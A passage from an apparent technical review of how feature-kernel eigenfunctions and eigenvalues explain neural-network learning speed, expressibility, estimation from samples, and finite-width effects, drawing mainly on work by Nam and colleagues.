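Real training takes steps of finite size, and a step with learning rate η multiplies the error along e_k by 1 − ηρ_k. If η exceeds 2/ρ_1, the error along e_1 grows, so the largest eigenvalue limits the learning rate for all the eigenfunctions. With η = 1/ρ_1, a single step removes the error along e_1, but reducing the error along e_3 to 1% of its initial value takes 63 steps. The nearly constant first eigenfunction therefore slows the learning of the others. Its large eigenvalue comes from the average activation, which carries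 no information about the input. For the 100 idealised ReLU neurons of the previous section, ρ_1 was about 48 times as large as the other eigenvalues.

*Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019) proves a similar result for the neural tangent kernel, where the hidden weights train too. After s steps, the part of the training error along the kernel's leading eigendirections is at most 2(1 − λ)^s times its initial size, plus a small remainder, where λ is the smallest eigenvalue among those directions.

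With unlimited data, a small eigenvalue only slows learning. The last layer eventually learns every component of the target that it can express, so it reaches the same function whatever the eigenvalues are. In practice, training stops at some point, and a direction with an eigenvalue a million times smaller than ρ_1 contributes almost nothing. Nam points out that the eigenvalues affect final performance when data are limited, because an eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue can then fit the examples before one with a small eigenvalue contributes much.

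Only the ratios between eigenvalues matter here. Doubling all activations quadruples every eigenvalue, but dividing the learning rate by four makes training proceed as before. Nam and colleagues therefore plot ρ_k/ρ_1 instead of ρ_k.

### The best summary of the activations

The order of the eigenfunctions has another justification, which does not involve training. Suppose we want to approximate the activation vector with only k functions of the input:

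Φ(x) ≈ g_1(x) v_1 + … + g_k(x) v_k,

where we may choose the functions g_j and the fixed vectors v_j freely. The choice with the smallest mean squared error is g_j = e_j and v_j = √ρ_j u_j for the k largest eigenvalues. The error is then the sum of the remaining eigenvalues, ρ_{k+1} + ρ_{k+2} + ….

To prove this, consider any k functions g_j and let h_1, …, h_m be an orthonormal basis of the space they span, so that m is at most k. The best approximation of a single activation Φ_i within this space is its projection, which captures Σ_j ⟨Φ_i, h_j⟩² of its mean square. Summed over all activations, the captured amount is

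Σ_j Σ_i ⟨Φ_i, h_j⟩² = Σ_j ⟨h_j, T[h_j]⟩,

because T[h] is the sum of the Φ_i, each weighted by ⟨Φ_i, h⟩. Expanding T in its eigenfunctions turns this into

Σ_l ρ_l s_l, with s_l = Σ_j ⟨h_j, e_l⟩².

The number s_l is the squared length of the projection of e_l onto the space, so it cannot exceed 1. The s_l sum to at most k, since each h_j has length one and contributes at most 1. The sum of the ρ_l s_l is therefore largest when s_l is 1 for the k largest eigenvalues and 0 for the others, which gives ρ_1 + … + ρ_k. The first k eigenfunctions achieve this maximum, which completes the proof. (If ρ_k and ρ_{k+1} are equal, other choices do equally well.) The result is the counterpart for functions of the Eckart–Young theorem on matrix approximation.

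The spectrum describes the activations, but it cannot show on its own whether a network's strong eigenfunctions are useful, because the definition of T does not involve the target. In the polynomial example, the first two eigenfunctions capture 95% of the total mean square of the activations but only 65% of the mean square of x², and they would capture none of a target proportional to e_3. Canatar and colleagues give a practical example with the neural tangent kernel of a two-layer network on handwritten digits. The spectrum for zeros and ones was very similar to the spectrum for eights and nines, but zeros and ones were much easier to tell apart.

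### Quality, utilisation and effective dimension

We therefore need to compare the eigenfunctions with the target directly. For a single output, the quality of e_k is the share of the target's mean square that lies along e_k:

⟨e_k, f*⟩² / ⟨f*, f*⟩.

For x² in the example, the qualities are 0.649, 0 and 0.351.

A network with C outputs has C target functions f*_1, …, f*_C. Let P be the projection onto the space they span, which sends each function to the closest linear combination of the targets. The quality of e_k is then

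Q*_k = ⟨e_k, P e_k⟩ / C,

provided that the targets are linearly independent. Otherwise the dimension of the space replaces C. The cumulative quality Π*(k) = Q*_1 + … + Q*_k measures how much of the space the first k eigenfunctions cover. Over all eigenfunctions, the total is 1 if the last layer can express all the targets, and less than 1 if it can't.

For classification, suppose all C classes are equally common, and the i-th target is 1 on class i and 0 elsewhere. Then the ⟨e_k, P e_k⟩ in the numerator is the average of m_i² over the classes, where m_i is the average of e_k over class i. It equals 1 if e_k takes a single value on each class, and 0 if e_k varies only within the classes. The constant function also scores 1, although it cannot distinguish any classes. With ten classes, a constant first eigenfunction therefore contributes 0.1 to the cumulative quality before the network has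 learned anything.

Utilisation replaces the targets with the functions the network has learned. If P̂ is the projection onto the span of the network's outputs, and the outputs are again linearly independent, the utilisation of e_k is ⟨e_k, P̂ e_k⟩/C. The cumulative utilisation is the running sum, and its total is always 1 because the outputs are combinations of the activations. A network that has learned the wrong function can have high utilisation and low quality in the same eigenfunctions.

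The version for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations squares the inner product in these formulas, as ⟨e_k, P e_k⟩²/C. This must be a mistake, because the squares for x² are 0.422, 0 and 0.123, which add up to 0.545 rather than 1, even though the last layer expresses x² perfectly. The squared and unsquared forms agree only if each eigenfunction lies entirely inside or entirely outside the space. The same passage also equates cumulative quality with cumulative power, which has no square. Nam squares the inner product in the utilisation but not in the quality.

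Cumulative power comes from Canatar and colleagues. For a single expressible target, it equals cumulative quality. With several outputs, the two can differ, because quality weights all directions in the target space equally, while summing each output's power gives more weight to larger outputs. The two are equal again when the classes are equally common.

Another measure summarises the spectrum in one number. Divide each eigenvalue by the sum of them all, so that the shares s_k = ρ_k/Σ_j ρ_j add up to 1. The effective dimension is the exponential of their entropy:

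D = exp(−Σ_k s_k ln s_k).

If d eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, D equals d. If one eigenvalue is much larger than all the others, D is close to 1. The shares in the polynomial example are 0.731, 0.217 and 0.052, with entropy 0.714 and effective dimension 2.04. Counting the first eigenfunction separately, as Nam and colleagues do, gives 2.63, because the large first eigenvalue no longer obscures how evenly the rest are spread.

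The effective dimension D is roughly the number of directions in which the activations vary appreciably, not the dimension of the space of functions the last layer can express. Dividing the third activation by ten lowers D from 2.04 to 1.76, but that space still has dimension three.

Applying the same formula to the utilisations gives the number of eigenfunctions the network relies on. Nam trained only the last layer of a convolutional network of width 1,024 on MNIST and reached 96.8% test accuracy. The effective dimension was 121 for the utilisations and 119 for the eigenvalues. The last layer could have used up to 1,024 eigenfunctions, but most of its output came from far fewer.

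### What fails when the features move

The results on expressibility and cost depend only on Φ and q, so they hold for any network at any point in training, with Φ taken at that point. The formula for speed also assumes fixed features, squared error and unlimited data.

With a finite training set, the derivation still works if we replace q by the uniform distribution over the training examples, but it then describes the error on those examples and not on new inputs. Squared error matters because it makes the equation linear. With cross-entropy loss, which is common in classification, T acts on the difference between the predicted probabilities and the labels. The probabilities are a nonlinear function of the outputs, so the components along different eigenfunctions influence each other.

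The assumption of fixed features is the hardest to defend, since ordinary training adjusts the hidden weights too. The neural tangent kernel then replaces the feature kernel in the equation for df/dt, and its eigenfunctions generally differ from those of T. So even at a single instant, ρ_k need not be the speed at which the network learns e_k. Still, if all parameters have the same learning rate, the loss falls at least as fast at every instant as it would if only the last layer were training, because adjusting the hidden weights can only add to the decrease.

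Over longer periods, e_k and ρ_k change. The coefficient ⟨f, e_k⟩ can then change even while the output f stays the same, and the last layer can become able to express functions it couldn't before. Nam and colleagues therefore interpret the formula for speed as describing what would happen if one froze the hidden layers at a given time and trained the last layer from there. They also argue that the last layer remains biased toward strong eigenfunctions during ordinary training, because it interacts with the rest of the network only through the activations. This is plausible, but the derivation doesn't prove it, since the hidden layers may strengthen a weak eigenfunction before the last layer has learned to use it.

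The features can start to depend on the target very early. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) calculates the effect of a single gradient step on very wide networks without nonlinear functions between the layers. Before the step, each layer's activations are a random projection of the input and have nothing to do with the labels. The step adds a term to the feature kernel of layer ℓ that is proportional to

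K y yᵀ K,

where y is the list of training labels and K the table of similarities between the training inputs. This term has a single direction, Ky, which is a version of the labels smoothed over similar inputs. Its size grows with the square of the learning rate and with ℓ(ℓ+1)(2ℓ+1)/6, a factor of 1 in the first layer and 55 in the fifth. If the term is large enough, it supplies the leading eigenfunction, and the spectrum from before the step is a poor guide to what follows.

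*How does feature learning reshape the function space?* simulates both situations for a target that depends on only one direction of the input. The leading eigenvector of an ordinary ReLU kernel had almost no overlap with a function of that direction. In a second kernel with a "spike" along the direction, the overlap grew with the strength of the spike. A trained two-layer network of width 400 approached the second kernel's accuracy as the training set grew, even though the network had to learn the direction from the data and the kernel had it built in.

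Measures such as cumulative quality remain well defined when the features change, but one has to recompute them each time. *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels* (2025) similarly points out that the theory of kernel-target alignment describes how a method behaves with a kernel chosen in advance. The paper also notes that cumulative power leaves out label noise, which affects how many eigenfunctions are worth fitting. It proposes a measure that includes this noise and can compare the same target before and after the kernel changes.

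## How accurately can eigenfunctions be estimated from data?

Since nobody knows the data distribution q exactly, we have to average over a sample of n inputs, x_1 to x_n. This gives an estimate of the matrix M,

M̂ = (1/n) Σ_i Φ(x_i)Φ(x_i)ᵀ,

whose eigenvalues ρ̂_k and unit eigenvectors û_k stand in for the true ones. The eigenvalues usually come out well. An individual eigenfunction can come out badly even from a large sample, but the space that the leading eigenfunctions span is much more reliable.

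### The algorithm

Run the n inputs through the network and write their activations as the columns of a matrix A, with p rows and n columns. The singular value decomposition splits A into a sum,

A = Σ_k s_k û_k v̂_kᵀ,

where the û_k are orthonormal lists of p numbers, the v̂_k are orthonormal lists of n numbers, and the singular values s_k run from the largest down. Since M̂ = AAᵀ/n, each û_k is an eigenvector of M̂ with eigenvalue s_k²/n. The estimates are therefore

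ρ̂_k = s_k²/n and ê_k(x) = √n û_k·Φ(x)/s_k.

The listing that Nam and colleagues published omits the factor n. As written, it makes every eigenvalue n times too large and gives each eigenfunction a mean square of 1/n instead of 1. This has little effect on their results, because they plot the ratios ρ_k/ρ_1 and rescale the functions before computing overlaps. The omission would matter when comparing raw eigenvalues from samples of different sizes.

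The number of inputs n should exceed the number of neurons p in the layer, since M̂ has at most n positive eigenvalues. If n is a small multiple of p, the decomposition takes on the order of p³ operations, or about a billion for a width of 1,000. Once the networks were trained, Nam and colleagues needed at most a few minutes on a laptop for all their experiments combined. The same calculation for the neural tangent kernel would need a matrix with one row per parameter instead of one per neuron, which is infeasible even for medium-sized image networks.

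### From the sample to new inputs

This procedure is a case of the Nyström method, a standard way of solving integral equations numerically. The method replaces the integral with an average over n points and solves the resulting matrix problem, which gives the values of an eigenfunction at those points. It then extends the eigenfunction to every other input x by using the eigenvalue equation itself:

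ê(x) = (1/(nρ̂)) Σ_i K(x, x_i) ê(x_i).

The values of ê_k on the sample are √n v̂_k. Substituting these and K(x, x_i) = Φ(x)·Φ(x_i) turns the sum into √n Φ(x)·(A v̂_k). Since A v̂_k = s_k û_k and nρ̂_k = s_k², this gives the formula for ê_k(x) above. Rosasco, Belkin and De Vito derive the same link between the Nyström extension and the singular value decomposition in *On Learning with Integral Operators* (2010) for general kernels, where Φ may have infinitely many entries. With a finite Φ, evaluating ê_k on a new image takes one pass through the network and one dot product.

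We need this extension to measure quality, the overlap between eigenfunctions and the target. Once a network fits its training set without error, its outputs equal the targets on every training input, so quality and utilisation are identical on those inputs, however badly the network does elsewhere. For example, Nam and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with shuffled labels. It reached 100% accuracy on the training images but 9.5% on test images, no better than guessing. Its eigenfunctions would have seemed excellent if measured on the training images. Nam and colleagues therefore average over the test set when they compute overlaps.

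The estimated eigenfunctions ê_k are exactly orthonormal on the sample used to compute them, but they overlap slightly on other inputs, especially those with small eigenvalues. Summing the target's shares along overlapping functions counts some parts of it twice. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, this pushed the cumulative quality and utilisation above 1. Nam and colleagues correct this with a QR decomposition, which takes the functions in order of decreasing eigenvalue and removes from each its components along the earlier ones. This leaves the span of the first k functions unchanged for every k.

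A small test set causes a different error, which the QR decomposition cannot fix. On m test inputs, every function is a list of m numbers, and m independent functions can reproduce any such list. Nam and colleagues observed a cumulative quality of exactly 1 for hidden layers with more activations than the 10,000 test images, but this value gives no information about those layers. The effect is still present in the narrower last hidden layer. Even if the target were pure noise, the span of p activations would contain a share p/m of its mean square on average. With 10,000 test images, this share is 5% for a width of 512 and 41% for a width of 4,096, and Nam and colleagues studied last hidden layers of both widths.

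The published algorithm also takes the inputs for M̂ from the training set. The hidden weights adapted to these inputs during training, so the activations on them may not be typical of activations on new inputs. A safer procedure would estimate M̂ from one part of the held-out data and measure the overlaps on another.

### A simulation with known eigenfunctions

With real data, the true eigenvalues and eigenfunctions are unknown, so the estimates can't be checked against them. Nam and colleagues therefore simulated p = 1,000 independent Gaussian activations, gave the k-th a variance of k^(−α), and drew n = 10,000 samples for each of several values of α. The true eigenvalues are then the variances k^(−α), and each true eigenfunction is a single activation divided by its standard deviation.

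The estimated eigenvalues were accurate except at the very end of the spectrum, for k close to 1,000. The eigenfunctions were accurate only where the eigenvalue was large compared with the median one. To judge them, Nam and colleagues compared the estimated eigenvector û_k with the true u_k and recorded 1 − |û_k·u_k|. (When they convert this dot product into an overlap between functions, they divide by √ρ_k where they should multiply, but the recorded errors do not use the conversion.)

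The span of the first k eigenfunctions was estimated more accurately than the k-th eigenfunction alone. The error for the span was the average share of the first k estimated eigenvectors that lies outside the span of the first k true ones, and it stayed below 0.25 for every k. This is one reason quality and utilisation are reported as running sums.

They conclude that the method is accurate enough for their purposes, since they mostly look at the first few eigenfunctions. In a power-law spectrum, however, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them shrink together, so the simulation cannot show which of the two affects the accuracy.

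### Why the eigenvalues come out well

The error in M̂ is an average of n independent deviations, so it shrinks like 1/√n. Let κ be the largest value of K(x, x), that is, the largest squared length of an activation vector. Rosasco and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ),

‖M̂ − M‖ ≤ 2√2 κ √τ/√n,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a probability of 95%, the right-hand side is about 5.4κ/√n. Weyl's inequality then says that no eigenvalue moves by more than the size of the error matrix, so |ρ̂_k − ρ_k| obeys the same bound for all k. Koltchinskii and Giné had already proved in 2000 that the estimated spectrum converges to the true one. Rosasco and colleagues present their own contribution largely as a simpler route to such results.

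The bound is the same for every eigenvalue, so it is very loose for small ones. For the polynomial feature map (1, x, x²) with x uniform from −1 to 1, κ is 3. With 10,000 inputs, the bound is 0.16, twice the third eigenvalue, 0.079.

The actual error is far smaller. To first order, ρ̂_k equals û_kᵀM̂û_k with û_k replaced by the true u_k, and this is ρ_k times the sample average of e_k(x)². Since e_k² has mean one, the relative error of the eigenvalue is simply the deviation of this average from 1. As Braun (2006), in *Accurate Error Bounds for the Eigenvalues of the Kernel Matrix*, reports, Koltchinskii and Giné proved the corresponding limit theorem: for a large sample, the error of an eigenvalue that occurs only once is approximately normal with standard deviation

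ρ_k √(Var(e_k²)/n).

In the polynomial example with 10,000 inputs, the standard deviations are 0.0022, 0.0030 and 0.0008. The third eigenvalue is therefore accurate to about 1%.

The formula also implies that an eigenvalue is hard to estimate when its eigenfunction is non-zero on very few inputs. Suppose an eigenfunction is non-zero on only one input in a thousand, with the same absolute value on each. Its square is then 1,000 on those inputs, and the variance of the square is 999. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten such inputs, and the relative error in the eigenvalue is 32%. The simulation could not reveal this problem because Gaussian activations have no such rare, large values.

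Braun turned the proportionality between error and eigenvalue into a bound for finite samples. For a kernel with finitely many positive eigenvalues, such as the feature kernel, it reads

|ρ̂_k − ρ_k| ≤ ρ_k ‖C‖.

The matrix C measures how far the true eigenfunctions are from orthonormal on the sample, and its norm here is the largest factor by which it stretches a vector. If the kernel has infinitely many eigenvalues, an additional term appears that does not shrink with ρ_k. In one of Braun's numerical examples, built from Legendre polynomials, even the best possible bound that ignores the size of the eigenvalue greatly overestimated the error for all but the first four eigenvalues.

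For the simulation of Nam and colleagues, we can work out ‖C‖ from the Marchenko–Pastur law of random matrix theory, which describes the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix estimated from pure noise. With ten samples per activation and a true variance of 1 in every direction, these eigenvalues range from about 0.47 to 1.73. ‖C‖ is therefore about 0.73, and Braun's bound guarantees each eigenvalue only to within 73%, although most of the estimates were much closer. The spread does explain the errors at the end of the spectrum. The decomposition finds the directions in which this particular sample varies least, so the smallest eigenvalues tend to come out too small.

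### Why eigenfunctions depend on gaps

An error that barely changes the eigenvalues can rotate the eigenvectors by a large angle. For example, sampling error might add 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries of a 2-by-2 diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1 and 0.98. The eigenvalues would become 1.004 and 0.976, a change of less than half a percent, but the eigenvectors would rotate by 22.5 degrees. If the second diagonal entry were 0.5, the same error would rotate them by only 1.1 degrees.

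The Davis–Kahan theorem makes this general. It bounds the sine of the angle between true and estimated eigenvectors by the size of the error matrix divided by the gap that separates their eigenvalue from the others, up to a constant that depends on the version. If two eigenvalues are exactly equal, the gap is zero and there is no single correct eigenvector to find. Rosasco and colleagues use a version for the whole span of the first k eigenfunctions. If the error is at most a quarter of the gap ρ_k − ρ_{k+1}, the projections onto the true and the estimated span differ by at most

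2‖M̂ − M‖/(ρ_k − ρ_{k+1}).

Gaps within the first k do not appear, because mixing these eigenfunctions with each other leaves their span unchanged.

These guarantees are again pessimistic. For the first two eigenfunctions of the polynomial example, Rosasco and colleagues' theorem requires about 66,000 inputs at 95% confidence before it says anything. A first-order calculation is more realistic. It gives the mean squared tilt of û_k towards another eigenvector u_j as

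ρ_j ρ_k E[e_j² e_k²] / (n (ρ_k − ρ_j)²).

In the polynomial example, the second and third eigenvectors typically tilt towards each other by about 1.4 degrees with only 1,000 inputs.

The formula also explains the pattern in the simulation. For independent Gaussian activations, the average in the numerator is 1. If the eigenvalues are ρ_k = 1/k, the squared tilt simplifies to jk/(n(j − k)²), so neighbouring eigenvectors mix the most. With 10,000 samples, the tenth estimated eigenvector has about 4% of its squared length along all the other true eigenvectors combined. For the fiftieth, the formula gives 83%, which is too large for the first-order approximation to hold, and the estimate is a mixture of neighbouring eigenvectors. Most of this mixing is within the first fifty or just across the boundary, so on average the first fifty estimated eigenvectors have only about 3% of their squared length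 outside the span of the first fifty true eigenvectors.

In *Higher-order spectral perturbation expansions II*, Stankewitz and Wahl (2026) prove a bound with the same dependence on the gaps, apart from a factor of log n and some smaller terms. They group equal eigenvalues and compare the eigenfunctions in each group only up to a rotation. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to calculate how many images a particular network needs. For eigenvalues that occur only once, it also assumes that a single limit applies to the size of every eigenfunction at every input. This excludes eigenfunctions that are large on rare inputs, unless the constants grow.

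A large eigenvalue therefore does not guarantee an accurate eigenfunction. Networks trained to classify images can have several large eigenvalues of almost the same size. These may all lie far above the median, the criterion Nam and colleagues took from their simulation, while the individual estimated eigenfunctions still change from one sample to the next. Comparing ê_k computed from two separate samples would reveal this.

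Estimation error affects cumulative quality less, at least when k falls at a clear gap in the spectrum, because cumulative quality depends only on the span of the first k eigenfunctions. Braun, Buhmann and Müller (2008) give a related guarantee for kernel PCA. If a few leading components are enough to reconstruct a function with unlimited data, a few are also enough in a finite sample, up to a negligible error.

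## What changes when the network has finite width?

A network of width p has at most p eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, however large the sample. If the features are frozen and the training set has more than p + 1 examples, the last layer cannot match most lists of target values, since it has only p weights and a bias to adjust.

At random initialisation, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions depend on the particular weights drawn, and a narrow network's are a poor approximation to a very wide network's.

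### Neurons as a random sample

Suppose we freeze a network with one hidden layer at its random initialisation. Neuron i has the activation Φ_i(x) = φ(v_i, x), where v_i is the list of its incoming weights, and all the v_i come independently from the same distribution. The feature operator is a sum with one term per neuron:

T[f] = Σ_i T_i[f], with T_i[f] = ⟨Φ_i, f⟩ Φ_i.

The sum grows with the number of neurons, so we divide by p before comparing networks of different widths. T/p is then an average of p independent random operators of rank one, and it approaches their expected value, the infinite-width operator T_∞. Its kernel is

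K_∞(x, x') = E[φ(v, x) φ(v, x')],

where the average runs over the weights v. Bach (2015), in *On the Equivalence between Kernel Quadrature Rules and Random Feature Expansions*, uses the same representation of an integral operator as an average over random features. T_∞ usually has infinitely many positive eigenvalues, which we call r_1, r_2, … from the largest down.

The size of the error follows from the rule for the variance of an average. If the norm of an operator is the square root of the sum of its squared eigenvalues, then

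E‖T/p − T_∞‖² = (E‖T_1‖² − ‖T_∞‖²)/p.

The operator T_1 has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the mean square of the activation Φ_1. If every neuron has mean square one, the typical error is therefore at most 1/√p, or about 0.03 for a width of 1,000. By Weyl's inequality, this error bounds the error in each eigenvalue. The argument is the same as the one for sampled inputs, with the roles of neurons and inputs swapped.

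Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht popularised random features in 2007 as a faster substitute for kernels that are slow to compute. For kernels that depend only on the difference x − x', they proved that the approximation is good for all pairs of inputs in a bounded region at once. According to Bach, the largest error shrinks like √(log p / p).

In a deeper network, the neurons of the last hidden layer receive the same inputs from the layer before, so they are independent only if we hold the earlier layers fixed. If we widen only the last hidden layer, its kernel has a limit that still depends on the random weights in the earlier layers. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) handles this one layer at a time. Once one layer's features have a deterministic limit, the next layer's kernel is again an average of independent terms and has a deterministic limit too.

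A convolutional layer applies each filter at many positions in the image, so a single random draw produces many activations. The widest frozen network that Nam and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had 90,000 activations but only 500 filters per layer, so the p in its 1/√p error is closer to 500.

### Which eigenvalues a given width can resolve

For example, let x be uniform from 0 to 2π, and let each neuron compute √2 cos(vx + b). The shift b is uniform from 0 to 2π, and v is a whole number drawn with probability 0.608/v². These are Rahimi and Recht's random Fourier features, restricted to whole-number frequencies. The eigenfunctions of T_∞ are √2 cos(vx) and √2 sin(vx), both with eigenvalue 0.304/v².

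A neuron with frequency v contributes only to the two eigenfunctions of that frequency, so the accuracy depends on how many neurons have that frequency. The table shows what to expect from 1,000 neurons. The last column is the typical relative error of the strength ⟨e, T[e]⟩/p along one of the two eigenfunctions.

| frequency v | eigenvalue of T_∞ | expected number of neurons | typical relative error |
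|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.304 | 608 | 4% |
| 3 | 0.034 | 68 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.0030 | 6 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.0005 | 1 | 124% |

On average, one neuron has frequency 25. If exactly one does, the network has one eigenfunction at that frequency instead of two, with a random shift b. If none does, the network cannot express that frequency. At most two neurons of the same frequency are linearly independent, so such a network has only about 65 eigenfunctions with positive eigenvalues, although its width would allow 1,000.

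The general error formula gives 0.028 for this network. By itself, this guarantees little beyond frequency 3, where the eigenvalue is 0.034. The table shows better results because the error in directions with small eigenvalues is also small. A reasonable rule of thumb is that a network of width p resolves the eigenvalues of T_∞ that are well above 1/p times the sum of all its eigenvalues. In the example, the sum is 1, and the eigenvalue falls to 1/1,000 at a frequency of about 17.

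### How many random neurons are enough?

Even if we choose its neurons freely, a network of width p has a mean squared error of at least r_{p+1} on some function with norm 1 under the infinite-width kernel. The first p + 1 eigenfunctions of T_∞ span a space of dimension p + 1, so some non-zero combination g of them is orthogonal to all p activations. We can scale g so that its squared norm under the kernel, Σ_k c_k²/r_k, equals 1, where c_k are its coefficients. Because g is orthogonal to the activations, the last layer's best approximation to it is zero, and the error is the mean square of g, Σ_k c_k². This is at least r_{p+1}, since none of the eigenvalues in the norm is smaller than r_{p+1}.

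Bach proves upper and lower bounds of this kind that depend only on the eigenvalues and match up to logarithmic factors. The lower bound holds for any choice of neurons, but the upper bound requires drawing them from a distribution that depends on the kernel and the data. Ordinary random initialisation can do much worse. In the cosine example, the best 1,000 functions would cover every frequency up to 500 and leave an error of 0.0000012. A random network of the same width probably misses at least one direction by frequency 15, where the eigenvalue is 0.0014.

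*Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* quantifies the effect of such a mismatch. If the eigenvalues fall like k^(−α), the bound on the squared error for a network of width p falls like (κ log p / p)^α, where κ measures how badly the distribution of the neurons suits the target functions. For ReLU neurons with inputs on a sphere in five dimensions, α is 7/4, so doubling the width divides the bound by about 3.4, apart from the logarithm. With a poorly scaled initialisation, κ is about 68, compared with 1 for ideally placed neurons. Replacing only 4.1% of the random neurons with ideally placed ones achieves 90% of the possible reduction in the bound. The calculation doesn't show that gradient descent would find the ideal places, but in the paper's experiments, training a small share of the neurons gave most of the improvement in most cases, including in networks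 with up to 15 layers.

Fewer neurons may be enough if the aim is only to match the infinite-width kernel's accuracy with limited data. With n training examples, kernel ridge regression (squared error plus a penalty on the weights) has an excess error of order 1/√n in the worst case. Earlier work had suggested that random features need a width proportional to n to match this. *Generalization Properties of Learning with Random Features* (Rudi and Rosasco, 2016) proved that a width of order √n log n is enough, provided that a best function exists in the kernel's function space. For 50,000 examples, √n log n is about 2,400, but this is only a rough guide because the theorem multiplies it by a constant.

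*Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2025) extends the result to gradient descent and its accelerated variants. This makes the result more relevant to frozen networks, whose last layer is usually trained by gradient descent rather than by solving the regression problem exactly. The number of steps then acts as the penalty, since stopping early leaves the weak eigenfunctions mostly unlearned.

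### When width and sample size grow together

So far, we have compared a finite network with its infinite-width limit at a fixed level of detail. Evaluating the kernel on more inputs adds more weak directions that the finite network has to approximate. Each entry of the n-by-n kernel matrix has an error of order 1/√p, and *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* gives an error of order n/√p for the whole matrix. The matrix's strong eigenvalues grow in proportion to n and remain distinguishable from the random error, but the error can hide the weak ones.

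In the simplest case, all n inputs are equally dissimilar, and the infinite-width kernel matrix is the identity, with every eigenvalue equal to 1. If we treat the activations of p random neurons as independent Gaussian numbers, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the finite-width eigenvalues. The non-zero ones spread from (1 − √(n/p))² to (1 + √(n/p))², and together they are called the bulk. With equal numbers of neurons and inputs, the bulk runs from 0 to 4. With 50,000 inputs and 512 neurons, 512 eigenvalues lie between about 79 and 118, and the rest are zero. The infinite-width eigenvalues are all 1 in both cases, so the difference comes only from the ratio of inputs to neurons.

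A direction that is stronger than the others can produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk. Suppose the infinite-width matrix has one eigenvalue ℓ and all the others are 1. According to random-matrix theory, the finite network has a separate eigenvalue for that direction only if ℓ exceeds 1 + √(n/p). With equal numbers of neurons and inputs, this threshold is 2. A direction with ℓ = 3 can then be detected but not recovered accurately. Its eigenvalue in the finite network is 4.5, just outside the bulk, but only half of the squared length of the corresponding eigenvector lies along the true direction. For ℓ = 10, the eigenvalue is 11.1 and the share rises to 89%.

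The constant function easily passes the threshold in a ReLU network. For nearly orthogonal inputs, the earlier idealised ReLU neurons give the constant direction a strength of about 0.159n, compared with 0.341 for the other directions. Theorists often choose activations that average to zero, which removes this outlier.

Fan and Wang (2020), in *Spectra of the Conjugate Kernel and Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out the bulk of the spectrum for deep networks at random initialisation, when the width grows in proportion to the number of inputs. ("Conjugate kernel" is another name for the feature kernel.) Assuming that the inputs are approximately orthogonal, they showed that the spectrum converges to a deterministic limit, which they computed by applying the Marchenko–Pastur calculation once per hidden layer. The prediction agreed with the spectra they observed on synthetic data and CIFAR-10.

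The bulk can also stay the same during training. In *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, Wang, Engel and colleagues (2023) let the width, the number of examples n and the input dimension grow together. For a two-layer network with a fixed last layer, they proved that gradient descent with small enough steps can fit the training data while changing the feature kernel's matrix by no more than a constant amount in total. This change is too small to alter the overall distribution of the n eigenvalues, but it is large enough to move a single eigenvalue out of the bulk. The network may therefore have learned a new feature even if the bulk is unchanged. In their experiments, such outliers appeared at large learning rates.

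The long tail of a measured spectrum therefore needs cautious interpretation. The random draw of the weights may be the main influence on the form of many of its eigenfunctions, and a second network with a different random seed would have different ones.

### How wide a frozen network must be

Because of the rank limit, training with frozen features takes roughly n neurons to fit n arbitrary target values exactly. Classification is easier because the output for the correct class only has to be the largest. Thomas Cover showed in 1965 that, for two classes with random labels, a linear classifier can typically separate about twice as many points as it has weights. Real labels are not random, which makes classification easier still.

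The widths Nam and colleagues found on MNIST, about 1,000 with frozen features and 20 with full training, are both far below the number of training images, 60,000. When the hidden layers are trained too, the last layer no longer needs many random functions.

On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the measurements vary more than the estimate of roughly one neuron per image suggests. Frozen networks with two and five layers fitted the training set at a width of about 10,000, a fifth of the number of images. With ten layers, even the widest network reached only 70% training accuracy. At a given width, depth made a frozen network worse at fitting the training set. One possible reason is that a random deep network tends to make the activations of different images more alike, which shrinks most of the eigenvalues. The last layer would then need very large weights to separate the images,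 even if enough eigenfunctions exist in principle.

Test accuracy kept improving with width after the two- and five-layer networks had fitted the training set. For standard residual and VGG networks on CIFAR-10, Nam and colleagues varied only the last hidden layer, from its usual width down to ten neurons. The frozen versions performed worse as the layer narrowed, but the fully trained versions hardly changed. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, width mattered more even with full training.

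### Does a large output scale freeze the features?

A common way to approximate lazy training in a network of ordinary width is to multiply its output by a large factor α and divide the loss by α². With squared error, this is equivalent to dividing the target by α. Earlier work suggested that training becomes lazy when α/√p is above 1.

Nam and colleagues tested this on 10,000 MNIST images with a four-layer fully connected network of width 256. They set α to 100, so α/√p was 6.25, well above the supposed threshold. They compared this network with one trained normally and one with frozen features, and computed the effective dimension of the utilisations for each.

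The normally trained network used close to ten eigenfunctions, one per class. The rescaled network used 18.7 and the frozen one 72.2. By this measure, rescaling moved the network away from normal training but left it far from frozen features. The frozen network reached only 85% training accuracy, so part of the difference may be because it learned a different, less accurate function.

In this experiment, the frozen network could not fit the images with its initial features and a last layer of 256 neurons, so any network of this width that does fit them must have changed its feature map. Nam and colleagues point this out and suggest repeating the experiment at a width where frozen features can also fit the data.

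The result doesn't contradict the theory of lazy training. A linearised network can use all of its parameters to fit the data, and the network in this experiment had more than 300,000 parameters for 10,000 images. A small change in the activations can also have a large effect if the output multiplies it by 100. The effective dimension of the utilisations shows that the network relied on different eigenfunctions than a frozen network would, but it doesn't measure how far the activations moved.

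### Do trained networks of different widths agree?

The independence argument is not enough for trained networks, because training makes the neurons depend on each other and on the data. Whether a wide-network limit with feature learning exists depends on how the initial weights and learning rates scale with width. In the standard parameterisation, this scaling can make networks of different widths behave differently. The maximal update parameterisation (μP) sets the scaling so that features change by a similar amount at every width.

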